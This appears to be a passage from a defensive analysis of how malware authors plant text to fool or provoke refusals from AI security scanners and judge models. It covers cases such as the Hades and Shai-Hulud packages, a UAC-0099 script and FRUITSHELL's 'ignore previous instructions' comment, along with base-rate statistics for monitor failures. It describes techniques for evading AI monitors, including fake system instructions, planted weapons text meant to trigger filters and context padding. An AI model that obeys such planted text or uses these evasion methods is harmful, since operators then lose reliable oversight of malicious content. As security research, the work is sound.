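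Refusals were far more common in a test of an AI agent. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs in which the agent might encounter injected instructions. By one of two scoring methods, 68.4% of the runs ended in an explicit refusal, 5.6% in full success for the attacker and 2.0% in partial success. This is a good result for an agent, which should refuse injected instructions. The refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a monitor will fail, because a monitor can ignore the planted instruction and still return a verdict on the file.

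Manipulation can also make a verdict less stable. Zhou and colleagues sent the same replies to GPT-4o-mini three times. Its verdicts disagreed on 0.5% of the replies without the added framing, and on 10.0% with the framing that had fooled it most often. Disagreement between repeated runs may therefore be a useful sign of manipulation, but taking the majority verdict only reduced the share of reversed verdicts from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4's repeated verdicts disagreed on just 0.33% of the framed replies, even though the framing that worked best on it reversed the verdict in all three runs for 11.9% of them.

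Low confidence is another possible sign. In one of the tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, an attack made Jev treat 19 of 79 flagged messages less strictly, and seven of those got through. Jev's confidence was low for all seven, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would have caught them, but seven cases are too few to rely on. The confidence figures for the GPT and GLM judges are weaker evidence, because the researchers had to ask those models to write a probability, which may not match the probabilities the models used to generate their answers.

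When manipulation changes a model's score, the written part of its answer may still describe the problem. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, Li, Xiong and colleagues found a wording that raised the score of every paper the model had originally rated low, but the reviews listed fewer weaknesses than before for only 27.8% of those papers. The equivalent in a monitor would be a low suspicion score alongside a reason that describes something dangerous. An operator who stores only the score would lose this evidence.

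Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom raised its score in these tests, but it listed fewer weaknesses for 39.0% of the papers it had rated low. Some of that may be normal variation between two runs. If variation does not explain all of it, a planted instruction can soften a report without changing its score, which would matter wherever a person reads the monitor's explanation to decide what to do.

### How parsers and tallies hide the outcome

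A parser can make an attack succeed even when the model resists it. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) describes this problem in MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge model writes its reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 in brackets. The standard parser takes the first bracketed number it finds. If the judge quotes a planted rating to object to it and then gives its own, lower rating, the parser records the planted one.

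Taking the last rating fixes this case, although a judge could also quote the planted rating at the end. Making a parser more lenient can reduce ordinary failures, but a parser that searches a long reply for anything resembling a verdict is more likely to pick up one that the model only quoted. A strict parser reports more errors, some of them on replies where a lenient parser would have returned a wrong verdict.

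How researchers count failures can also change a result considerably. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examines, without any attack, whether rewriting changes a safety judge's verdict. Three of the four judges returned readable JSON every time, but Gemini Flash returned malformed JSON in 153 of 735 comparisons. Its verdict changed in 7.6% of cases if those are excluded and in 26.6% if each one counts as a change, so the true rate is somewhere between.

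When researchers discard unreadable answers, as Cloudflare did in at least one of its comparisons, the published success rate covers only the cases in which the model returned a verdict and leaves out how often it failed to return one. An operator who tests a monitor on deliberately manipulated files should count correct verdicts, wrong verdicts and failures separately, and keep every file in the total. The share of failures in that total estimates the probability of a failure given manipulation, which is the missing half of the likelihood ratio, at least for the attacks tested.

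### What a valid verdict shows

A valid verdict shows that the call finished and the parser accepted an answer. It is also evidence about the content, and its strength depends on how well the monitor performs when someone is trying to mislead it. Suppose a monitor returns the following results on three groups of 100 files (the numbers are invented).

| Content | Allowed | Blocked | Monitor failure |
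|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Malicious, no attempt to manipulate the monitor | 10 | 89 | 1 |
| Malicious, with an attempt to manipulate the monitor | 40 | 55 | 5 |

An "allow" is 9.8 times as probable for a harmless file as for a malicious file without manipulation (98 ÷ 10), but only 2.45 times as probable as for a malicious file with manipulation (98 ÷ 40). The verdict is still evidence that the file is harmless, but much weaker evidence than the monitor's accuracy on ordinary malware would suggest. An operator who has tested the monitor only on ordinary malware will not know the 2.45 figure.

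In this example, failures are five times as common among manipulated files as among the others, so a failure is a reason to look more closely. But for every manipulated file that causes a failure, eight get through with a valid verdict. Investigating every failure would miss those eight, and a week without failures would not show that nobody had tried to manipulate the monitor.

A correct verdict does not rule out an attempt either. The monitor judges the 55 blocked files in the last row correctly, and all of them contain one. A wrong verdict does not prove an attempt, since the monitor also allows ten malicious files that contain no attempt to mislead it. Real monitors can miss far more than that. In Cloudflare's test, the seven models missed between 10% and 41% of the malicious scripts before anyone added notices.

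## Refusals that the content was written to provoke

In most of those experiments, the researchers planted text to obtain a favourable verdict. In June 2026, security researchers reported malware whose developers had instead planted text to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse the file. Such cases are good evidence that people try to cause monitor failures on purpose, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens or how well it works.

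### The packages of June 2026

Malware authors were writing text for AI scanners at least a year earlier. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample that told any model reading it to ignore its previous instructions. The sample looked like a prototype or a single component, and the researchers could only speculate about the author's motives. The instruction failed against some of the models they tried. The notices to AI reviewers described in Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) were a variation on this method, and both work only if the model obeys or believes the text.

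By 12 June 2026, some attackers had found a method that may require neither. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that day that they had uploaded new malicious packages to the Python Package Index, the main public repository of Python software. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) names three sets of samples in this wave: Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades.

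*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical description of one payload file. The file began with a long comment, which is text that a computer skips when it runs a program. The comment contained fake system instructions, imitating those an operator gives a model, and material on subjects that AI providers restrict, which Schneier identifies as nuclear and biological weapons. The malware came after the comment, disguised as a long array of character codes that the program would decode and run.

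The two parts of the comment can cause a refusal in different ways. The fake instructions affect the monitor only if the model responds to them. The restricted material can also trigger a separate safety filter, even if the model would have ignored the comment. The description Schneier quotes lists refusals, confused answers and premature verdicts as possible effects on weakly designed scanners but gives no measurements.

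According to ESET, a security company that later reviewed these cases, StepSecurity researchers found that other files in the same campaign took a more traditional approach, telling the model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. The same campaign could therefore produce a refusal on one file and an ordinary-looking "allow" on another.

The comment was useful mainly against scanners that relied on a language model to make the first decision. Other kinds of detection still worked, including rules that search for known patterns, checks for unusually random data and observation of the program's behaviour.

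### One file, several routes

Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, tested a related file from the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through packages on npm, the main registry of JavaScript software. The attackers had left a real library in place as cover and added a script that ran when someone installed the package. The script suppressed the error if the hidden payload crashed, so the installation still appeared to succeed. The file opened with text that resembled classified documents about weapon systems and contained no request for a "safe" verdict.

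Cohen gave the same file to several models through chatbots, the providers' programming interfaces (APIs) and a coding agent, and also to a model running on a local computer.

| Model and route | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, by every route tested, including the coding agent Claude Code | Blocked by the safety filter |
| Gemini, through its API | Blocked by the safety filter |
| Gemini, through its chatbot | Identified the malware |
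| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Reported both the planted text and the hidden payload |
| Qwen, on a local computer | Reported both the planted text and the hidden payload |

A blocked model may still have understood the file. In some cases Cohen could watch the model note the suspicious code, the attempt to disguise it and the planted text before the filter replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal. The filter acts without using the model's judgment about whether the material is there to be used or only examined. The operator receives a refusal even though the model had already written enough to justify blocking the package.

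If the block comes halfway through the answer, the filter may have reacted to the model's own description of the weapons text or the malware, because an accurate description of dangerous material can resemble dangerous material. Cohen's test does not show which part of the exchange set off the filter.

Gemini's two results show that a model's name is not enough to predict a refusal. Cohen attributes the difference to filters, since a provider can apply different ones to the same model in its chatbot and its API. An operator who receives a refusal from the API and then a full analysis of the same file from the chatbot might mistake the refusal for a random fault, when it came from a filter that the chatbot lacked.

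The location of the planted text matters for some monitors but not others. Cohen argues that a filter that evaluates a whole file at once would react to the text wherever it was. An agent that reads the file in order can stop at text near the top before it reaches any code, so its refusal may mean that it has seen none of the program.

Cohen recommends enclosing the file in clear markers and telling the model to treat everything inside as data. That should help when the model mistakes the planted text for a request. But it may do little, by Cohen's account of the filter, when the refusal comes from a separate system that scans the input for forbidden subjects. An operator could then receive a refusal every time, even if the model treats the file correctly.

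The experiment used one file, and Cohen does not say how many times it was run. The results also reflect the providers' settings in June 2026, which Cohen expects to change. More seriously, the experiment did not compare the results with those for the same file without the opening text. Safety filters also block ordinary malware and even defenders' logs, as Hugging Face discovered during its own investigation, so the payload alone might have triggered Claude's filter. The weapons text is a plausible cause because it was written to look like material the filters are meant to block, but the test does not show how many of the refusals would have happened without it.

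### A script used against a target in Ukraine

The method soon appeared in an attack on a specific target in Ukraine. A Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 used a script in the early stages of the attack, and a comment in the script contained a decoy request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reported the attack on 31 August. ESET, which named the technique GuardBreaker, published a fuller discussion in September.

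The script was written to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that brings further malware onto a computer. Only UAC-0099 is known to use MATCHBOIL. These two facts are the evidence that the script was malicious, and that evidence would be just as strong without the comment.

The evidence of targeting is also strong. The decoy had no effect when the script ran, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for putting it in a program that downloads malware. UAC-0099 also tried to avoid analysis in other recent attacks, where its malware checked whether the computer was running IDA or Wireshark, tools that investigators use to examine programs and network traffic.

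It is unclear whether the decoy worked, because ESET reports no test of it against a model and no case of a scanner at the target refusing to read the script. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group was allowing for an AI system in the target's defences. That may be right, but adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the group could have included it in case someone used an AI scanner, without knowing anything about this target.

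ESET also describes a different approach, in which an npm package's main file repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times. This was apparently meant to fill the model's context window so that the malicious code after it couldn't practically be analyzed. Depending on how the scanner handles long files, the result could be an error, a truncated answer or a normal verdict from a model that never received the malicious part.

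The last possibility is the hardest to notice. In its experiment with 100 scripts, Cloudflare had to shorten 47 to fit the models' limits. Before the researchers added notices addressed to AI reviewers, the models detected nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 17.6% of those over 3 megabytes. Truncation explains only part of this, because the models also missed malicious code in large files that fit their limits. The large scripts contained long stretches of legitimate library code, so size alone does not show that an author was trying to defeat a monitor. Still, someone who wants to avoid detection may do better with a long file that gets an ordinary verdict than with content that provokes a conspicuous refusal.

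A refusal can help an attacker even if the operator never mistakes it for a clean result. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* points out that refusals can slow or halt an investigation, and that the attacker may finish the job while the case is being passed to a person. ESET makes a similar point about AI agents, which attackers could steer towards actions that need human approval. The rules for handling refusals therefore have to allow for attackers who hope the scanner fails open and for those who simply want a delay.

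### What the 35% figure measures

The cases so far concern single files or campaigns. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) is broader, covering 84 samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026. Cisco's security research group, Talos, published the study on 8 October. The samples belong to four malware families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

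The first was FRUITSHELL, a simple script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a two-line comment for AI readers. According to the comment, the file doesn't need to be analysed because it only generates prime numbers, but the script contains no code that does so.

In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, Talos found the same comment word for word in nine more scripts. They came from at least four actors, and none was a version of FRUITSHELL. Whoever wrote them had evidently borrowed the comment, so an accidental copy is unlikely. The borrowing also shows that this kind of targeting requires little skill.

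Fetterman's main result is that, even with the most effective techniques, only about 35% of the tests ended the way the attacker wanted. This is not a refusal rate, because a false clean verdict also benefits an attacker and the figure does not separate the two outcomes. Fetterman's definition of the category includes any malware with natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis. FRUITSHELL's comment, at least, was plainly meant to get a clean verdict.

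The 35% figure is hard to use for interpreting a monitor failure because it doesn't separate successful attacks that ended in refusals from those that ended in false clean verdicts. Only the refusals would appear in a log of monitor failures, so successful attacks could have caused visible failures in anywhere from 0% to 35% of runs. The figure also applies only to the best techniques, so the average technique did worse.

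The headline figure is given without the models or the number of runs, and both affect how much can be concluded from it. Seven successes in 20 runs would give 35%, but the true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. With 700 successes in 2,000 independent runs, the range would narrow to about 33% to 37%.

An average can also hide large differences between models. In a test of three models with equal numbers of runs, the overall rate would be about the same whether the text steered each model about a third of the time or steered one every time and the others never. Cohen's results for the Shai-Hulud file look more like the second pattern, since every Claude route was blocked and the local model was unaffected. An operator therefore cannot assume that 35% is even roughly right for a particular monitor.

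Fetterman concludes that such text is easy to add, inconsistent in its effects and always detectable, because a model can only read it in plain text. The last claim needs some qualification, since a search program can read the text and still fail to recognise it. Searching for FRUITSHELL's exact comment would find the nine copies but miss a new wording. A broader search would also find innocent files, such as articles about these attacks and samples that security teams use for testing.

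### A provoked refusal without apparent malware

In a case from October 2026, a web script made AI models refuse to analyse it, but unlike the code in the malware reports, it appeared to do ordinary bot protection (distinguishing human visitors from automated programs). Its authorship and purpose remain unconfirmed.

People who run bots can ask a model to explain a website's protection script and then use the explanation to get around it. The author may have wanted to provoke refusals to make this harder. If so, the author deliberately interfered with AI analysis to protect a website. A security monitor reading the same page would then fail because of text written mainly for somebody else's model.

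That explanation is only a guess, and a script that appears to protect a website may also do something else. Still, the refusal and the text that seems designed to cause it make targeting probable. But an operator who treated every such refusal as proof of malware might block an ordinary website.

The scripts that Cloudflare found in March 2026 are also not typical malware. Its researchers noticed the messages to AI reviewers during a surge in scripts that used its network for VPNs and proxies, which relay people's internet traffic. Relaying traffic this way can be an abuse of a hosting service, which gives the author a reason to deceive its reviewers even if the script does not steal data or damage anyone's computer.

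### Why the cases do not give a rate

None of these reports shows what share of refusals is provoked, because the researchers started with files that were already suspect rather than a representative set of refusals. The package Cohen examined had several warning signs that could be found without an AI model. For example, it ran a script during installation, although it supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything. ESET was investigating an attack by a known group.

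Talos selected its samples even more directly. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents the toolkit behind the study as a way to hunt, classify and track malware that involves AI. Its filters look for language addressed to automated analysis. This is a sensible way to study the technique, but every sample in the resulting collection will contain some form of it, so the collection cannot show how common the technique is among all malware, let alone among all the files that cause refusals.

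Two hypothetical services each have 15 deliberately provoked refusals in a month. The first also has 985 refusals of innocent material or of ordinary malware whose author never thought about AI, while the second has five such refusals.

| | Provoked refusals | Other refusals | Share provoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First service | 15 | 985 | 1.5% |
| Second service | 15 | 5 | 75% |

Researchers who search both services for text that targets AI scanners will find the same 15 files in each and could write the same article about them. A reader of that article couldn't tell whether a new refusal at either service was probably provoked, because the article wouldn't include the number of other refusals. Those rarely make news, since there is no attacker to describe.

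The number of samples also doesn't show how many people use the method. Talos's 84 samples come from four families, and one author can produce many versions of the same program. The nine scripts with FRUITSHELL's comment are better evidence that the idea has spread, since Talos could attribute them to at least four actors. Even so, they show only that several people copied it, not how common it is among malware authors.

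Selection effects can also make provoked refusals look rarer than they are. If a scanner treats a refusal as a clean result, the package may pass without anybody opening it, so the attacks that work best are the least likely to appear in a report. Researchers are also more likely to find text that names AI tools or mentions weapons than text that disrupts a scanner less obviously.

To estimate the share for one monitor, an operator would have to investigate every file in a random sample of its refusals, including files that look harmless. Investigating only suspicious files would bias the estimate, which is also why the published cases are unsuitable for this purpose. Some cases would remain unclear, as the bot-protection script does.

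## How far a failure should raise suspicion

An operator who has estimated both halves of the likelihood ratio can calculate how suspicious a single failure is. It is often surprisingly weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary failures, even at a low rate, can far outnumber those caused by attackers.

### Bayes' rule

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which shows how an observation should change the probability of an explanation. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

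odds of targeting after a failure = odds before × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical service, 1 item in 10,000 targets the monitor. The monitor fails on 30% of those items and on 1% of innocent ones, so the likelihood ratio is 30% ÷ 1%, or 30. The odds that an item targets the monitor are 1 to 9,999 before a failure and 30 to 9,999 after it, which is a probability of about 0.3%.

Counting items gives the same answer. The table shows the counts for a million items and adds a second monitor that fails on only 0.01% of innocent items.

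| | Fails on 1% of innocent items | Fails on 0.01% of innocent items |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on items that target the monitor | 30 | 30 |
| Failures on innocent items | 9,999 | 100 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 30 | 3,000 |
| Chance of targeting after a failure | 0.3% | 23% |
| Likelihood ratio of a valid verdict | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Chance of targeting after a valid verdict | about 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 14,000 |

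The attackers are equally successful in both columns. A failure of the second monitor is much stronger evidence only because that monitor rarely fails by accident.

A valid verdict barely changes the odds. Of the 100 items that target the monitor, 70 produce one, so the mere fact that the monitor returned a usable answer multiplies the odds of targeting by about 0.7. The chance of targeting is low afterwards mainly because it was low to begin with. (Whether the verdict was "allow" or "block" is further evidence, with a ratio of its own.)

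The 30% is the least certain number in the example. Fetterman's study of malware aimed at AI tools is compatible with anything from 0% to 35%, even for the best techniques. If the true figure were 3%, the 23% in the table would fall to about 3%. The base rate matters just as much. If 1 item in 1,000 targeted the monitor, the two probabilities would be about 3% and 75%.

An operator who doesn't know the base rate can still calculate what it would take for a failure to make targeting more likely than not. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 10,000. If 30% of targeting items cause failures, the monitor could fail on no more than 0.003% of innocent ones. Establishing that would take about 100,000 independent test runs on innocent items without a failure, by the rule of three.

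### The base-rate problem

Security researchers faced this problem long before language models were used as monitors. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems, which search computer records for signs of a break-in. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), introduces the problem with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and conclude that the chance is 99%.

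Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records show an attack. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 innocent records, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of the intrusive records, 58% would still be correct. But with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct, even if the detector caught every intrusive record. Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were assumptions, but whenever attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false.

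The same is true of monitor failures. Even if every targeting item caused a failure, the likelihood ratio in the first column of the table would rise only from 30 to 100, and the chance of targeting would then be 1%. Lowering the ordinary failure rate can raise the ratio without limit, so an operator who wants failures to be informative should start by fixing the parser and the prompt. Failures also start out as weaker evidence than Axelsson's alarms, because alarms are designed and tuned to go off during an attack and stay quiet otherwise, while parse errors aren't designed to detect anything.

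Axelsson also cited research in power stations and factories suggesting that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. If only 0.3% of failed items targeted the monitor, someone would have to open more than 300 of them, on average, to find one that did.

### What later studies found

The fallacy is now well known, but it still affects research. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, found it in three of 30 papers from leading security conferences. A more common problem is testing detectors on collections that contain many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of systems meant to detect when somebody has taken control of an AI agent. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test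 samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

In their own tests, one simple detector scored a hijacked agent higher than an innocent one about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, though, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real, or one for every 12 false alarms.

Several researchers now report results at a more realistic base rate, although that rate is still hard to choose. *PreAct-Bench* assumes that 8% of cases are malicious. Its developers used the rate of malicious requests from users as the closest available substitute for the rate of misbehaviour by models. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go beyond their instructions, a language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest. At the test set's rogue rate of 8.1%, about 60% of the judge's alarms were real. The judge's likelihood ratio is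 17, so at the invented base rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

Detectors can still be usefully compared when the base rate is low. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates AI tools that look for faulty citations, notes that detection rates and false alarm rates stay the same as the base rate changes. A tool with a higher likelihood ratio therefore keeps its advantage, but at a low base rate very few of its alarms may be real. When 2% of citations were bad, 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged were false alarms.

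Some alarms would be weak evidence at any base rate because their likelihood ratios are so low. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compares several prompt-injection detectors, each set to flag 1% of innocent inputs. They caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks, which gives ratios from 0.9 to 12.5. At the lower end, a flag is no evidence of an attack. The test used a deliberately varied mixture of attacks, and a detector may do better on the attacks a particular service receives.

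### Unusual does not mean hostile

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described a related problem while explaining why machine learning had seldom succeeded in practical intrusion detection. Many systems learned what normal network traffic looked like and reported anything else. An operator who received a report knew only that the traffic was unfamiliar, and still had to find out whether it was an attack or a harmless change. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap.

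A rare monitor failure is evidence of targeting only if targeting makes that failure more likely. Suppose a model returns garbled text once in 10,000 runs on innocent files. If files that target the monitor also produce garbled text once in 10,000 runs, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the operator learns nothing from a garbled answer about whether the file is an attack, even though such answers are rare.

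Harmless text about attacks often looks suspicious too. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a prompt-injection detector that scored almost perfectly on examples similar to its training data. It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the detector would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) attributes 30% of another detector's false alarms to technical instructions, 26% to discussions of security or platforms, 20% to words with more than one meaning, and 16% to creative writing or role-play.

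The likelihood ratio can vary considerably with the kind of innocent content a detector sees. The simple detector tested by Abbasi and colleagues caught 77.1% of the hijacked agents. It wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary innocent sessions, but 38.7% of innocent sessions designed to be hard to tell from attacks. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 6.5 against the ordinary sessions and only 2 against the difficult ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, about 12% of alarms would be real with the ordinary sessions and about 4% with the difficult ones.

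### A separate ratio for each kind of failure

A single likelihood ratio for all failures hides the differences between types of failure. The next table breaks down the first hypothetical monitor's failures by type, with rates that add up to the same 30% and 1% as before.

| Type of failure | Rate if the item targets the monitor | Rate if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of targeting afterwards |
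|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 2% |
| Parse error | 8% | 0.4% | 20 | 0.2% |
| Empty or truncated answer | 1.8% | 0.2% | 9 | 0.09% |
| Timeout | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.7 | 0.007% |
| All failures | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.3% |

An operator who used the combined ratio of 30 for every type of failure would underestimate how strongly a refusal suggests targeting. They would also treat a timeout as suspicious when, for this monitor, it slightly lowers the odds of targeting. The real ratios will differ for every monitor. If attackers mostly try to overload the model with very long files, truncation and timeouts could have the highest ratios.

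How far a refusal should raise suspicion also depends on the type of content. In the invented baseline above, the monitor refused 1 of 6,000 English source files and 73 of 500 malware reports. If 20% of targeting items in both groups cause a refusal, the likelihood ratio is 1,200 for source files and about 1.4 for malware reports. The base rate of manipulation may also differ between groups, since strangers' uploads are more likely to contain it than documents written by staff.

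Dividing the data this finely leaves few examples in each group, and some groups will have no failures. A group with no observed failures can still have a nonzero failure rate, so its likelihood ratio should not be treated as infinite. If 3,000 runs produce no refusals, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the refusal rate at 0.1%. With a 20% refusal rate on targeting files, the operator can claim a ratio of at least 200, but the test doesn't support a claim of 10,000.

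A failure is also easy to mistake for a verdict. Abbasi and colleagues tested a monitor whose default rule treats any answer the parser can't read as a sign of hijacking. When the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it refused 174 times in one of the two benchmarks, and each refusal counted as a flag. The refusals raised its false alarm rate from 2.8% to 3.8%, so more than a quarter of the false alarms were not judgements by the model. The researchers have published the raw output of every call, so somebody could count the refusals on hijacked and innocent sessions and calculate a ratio for refusals alone. That ratio would not measure reactions to the planted text, because this monitor saw only the agent's actions, not the web pages or messages the agent had read.

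### Repeated failures on one item

If a file causes a failure, an operator may send it to the monitor twice more to check. If it fails both times, multiplying the three ratios of 30 together is correct only if the failures were independent, meaning that an innocent file that had failed once was no more likely than any other innocent file to fail again. The combined ratio would then be 27,000, which gives a 73% chance of targeting.

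That is rarely true. A harmless article about explosives may trigger the same safety filter every time, and a file that is too long will fail on every attempt. Suppose half of innocent failures have a lasting cause like these, and the other half come from passing faults that almost never happen three times in a row. About 0.5% of innocent files will then fail all three times. If every targeting file that fails once fails all three times, the likelihood ratio for three failures is 30% ÷ 0.5%, or 60. The chance of targeting is then about 0.6%, rather than 73%.

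The retries were still useful because they ruled out most temporary faults. Further attempts with the same monitor add almost no evidence, since deliberately planted text and an innocent difficulty can both cause a failure every time.

Alarms also cluster in practice. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector set to flag 5% of an agent's harmless calls. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one, but only 59% did, because many flags fell in the same episodes. Three flags in one episode were therefore less unusual than the 5% rate would suggest.

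Some researchers have proposed waiting for more evidence before responding to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is expensive when most are false. For a monitor, waiting is most useful if the later evidence comes from a different source, such as another of the author's files or a person who reads the first file.

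### When attackers learn the rule

A likelihood ratio describes the attacks people were using when it was measured. Axelsson noted that once a detection system is on sale, its makers can no longer keep its rules secret, and skilled intruders will change their methods to avoid it.

Abbasi and colleagues showed that a detector's likelihood ratio can fall sharply when the planted text is made longer. Their simple detector had learned to associate short tool outputs with hijacked sessions, probably because of how the benchmark's creators had generated the data. An attacker who controls a web page or message also controls its length. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each hijacked session, the share of those sessions the detector caught fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. It still flagged 19.2% of the innocent sessions, so its likelihood ratio fell from 4 to about 0.17, and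 an alarm became evidence that the session was innocent. The researchers did not test whether the longer text would still have hijacked the agent.

The same could happen with monitor failures. If a service lets content through when its monitor fails, attackers have a reason to provoke failures, and the ratio will be high. Suppose the operator starts blocking content whenever the monitor fails. Attackers who can test their files in advance will discard those that cause a refusal and submit the ones that get a clean verdict. The share of targeting items that cause a failure might fall from 30% to 2%, and with an ordinary failure rate of 1%, the ratio would fall from 30 to 2. The new rule may have been worthwhile because it closed off an easy method of attack, but the remaining failures would be mostly accidents.

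Attackers can also exploit the staff's experience of false alarms. Axelsson mentions old security advice that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to hearing it go off for no reason. An attacker could similarly send a service harmless files that make its monitor fail, until staff stop checking the failures.

### Several failures from one source

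Several failures from one customer, website or software publisher may be more informative than a single one. Suppose a monitor fails on 1% of innocent items, and one source has sent 200 items. The operator would expect 2 failures but finds 6.

If failures are independent, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the approximate chance of each possible number. With 2 failures expected, the chance of exactly k failures is:

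e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The chances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 failures are 13.5%, 27.1%, 27.1%, 18.0%, 9.0% and 3.6%. They add up to 98.3%, so an innocent source has about a 1.7% chance of 6 or more failures.

Six failures in 200 items are suspicious if the operator had a reason to examine that source before counting, but much less so if the operator searched every source for the worst one. Among 1,000 innocent sources that each sent 200 items, about 17 would have 6 or more failures by chance. If two other sources really were targeting the monitor and also had 6 or more failures, the operator would have a list of about 19 suspects, of which about 17 were innocent.

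Courts have made this mistake in cases against nurses and doctors. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) give the example of 1,000 events that occur at random over a year. The chance of 8 or more on one particular day is less than 1%, but the chance that at least one day will have 8 or more is over 93%. They also warn against confusing the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent with the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. The 1.7% is a probability of the first kind. To calculate the second, the operator needs Bayes' rule and therefore a base rate for hostile sources.

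One remedy is to set a stricter threshold when checking many sources. To keep the chance of accusing even one of 1,000 innocent sources below 5%, the operator can divide 5% by 1,000 and flag a source only if an innocent one would have less than a 0.005% chance of producing as many failures. If 2 failures are expected, the threshold is 10. But a source with 7 or 8 deliberately provoked failures would then escape notice.

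Another option is to treat the first 6 failures only as a reason to look further, and to count failures again over the source's next 200 items. Of the 17 innocent sources that crossed the threshold by chance, about 0.3 would be expected to cross it again. The second count should exclude the first 200 items, because the operator chose the source based on the failures in them.

Even a cluster too large to be chance may have an innocent cause. In 2003, a Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murdering patients, after a witness put the probability of so many deaths on her shifts at 1 in 342 million. According to Green and colleagues, that number came from an unrealistic model, biased data and an incorrect multiplication of results from three hospitals. The probability may have been as high as 1 in 25, and a court acquitted her in 2010. Green and colleagues also describe a rise in deaths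 on an English neonatal ward that aroused similar suspicions, until a statistician identified when it began and a neonatologist recognised the date as the day the ward changed its milk formula supplier.

The equivalent for a monitor might be a source that sends unusually long files or uses a template that confuses the parser. Its 200 items would then tend to fail together, and the 1.7% would be too low because it assumes that failures are independent. The expected number of failures may also be wrong. In the invented baseline, the monitor failed on 10% of Greek source code, so an operator should expect 20 failures in 200 Greek files, and 6 would be unusually few.

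## Adding checks that make manipulation easier to notice

Parse errors and refusals are often weak evidence of an attack, but an operator can add checks designed to reveal attacks. Some use a question with a known answer, and others look for unusual patterns in the text, in the model's internal activity or in the verdicts of several monitors. Some of these checks are far better evidence than a parse error on the kind of content researchers built them for, but many do much worse on other content or against attackers who know about them.

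### The known-answer check

The operator generates a random string (the key) that the author of the content cannot know in advance. The operator adds a short instruction before the content, telling a language model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows. If the reply does not contain the key, the operator flags the content, because something in it may have kept the model from following the instruction.

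Let k be the key, s(k) the instruction that contains it, x the content and g(...) the model's reply. The operator flags x if:

k ∉ g(s(k) + x)

The symbol ∉ means "does not appear in", and the plus sign joins two pieces of text.

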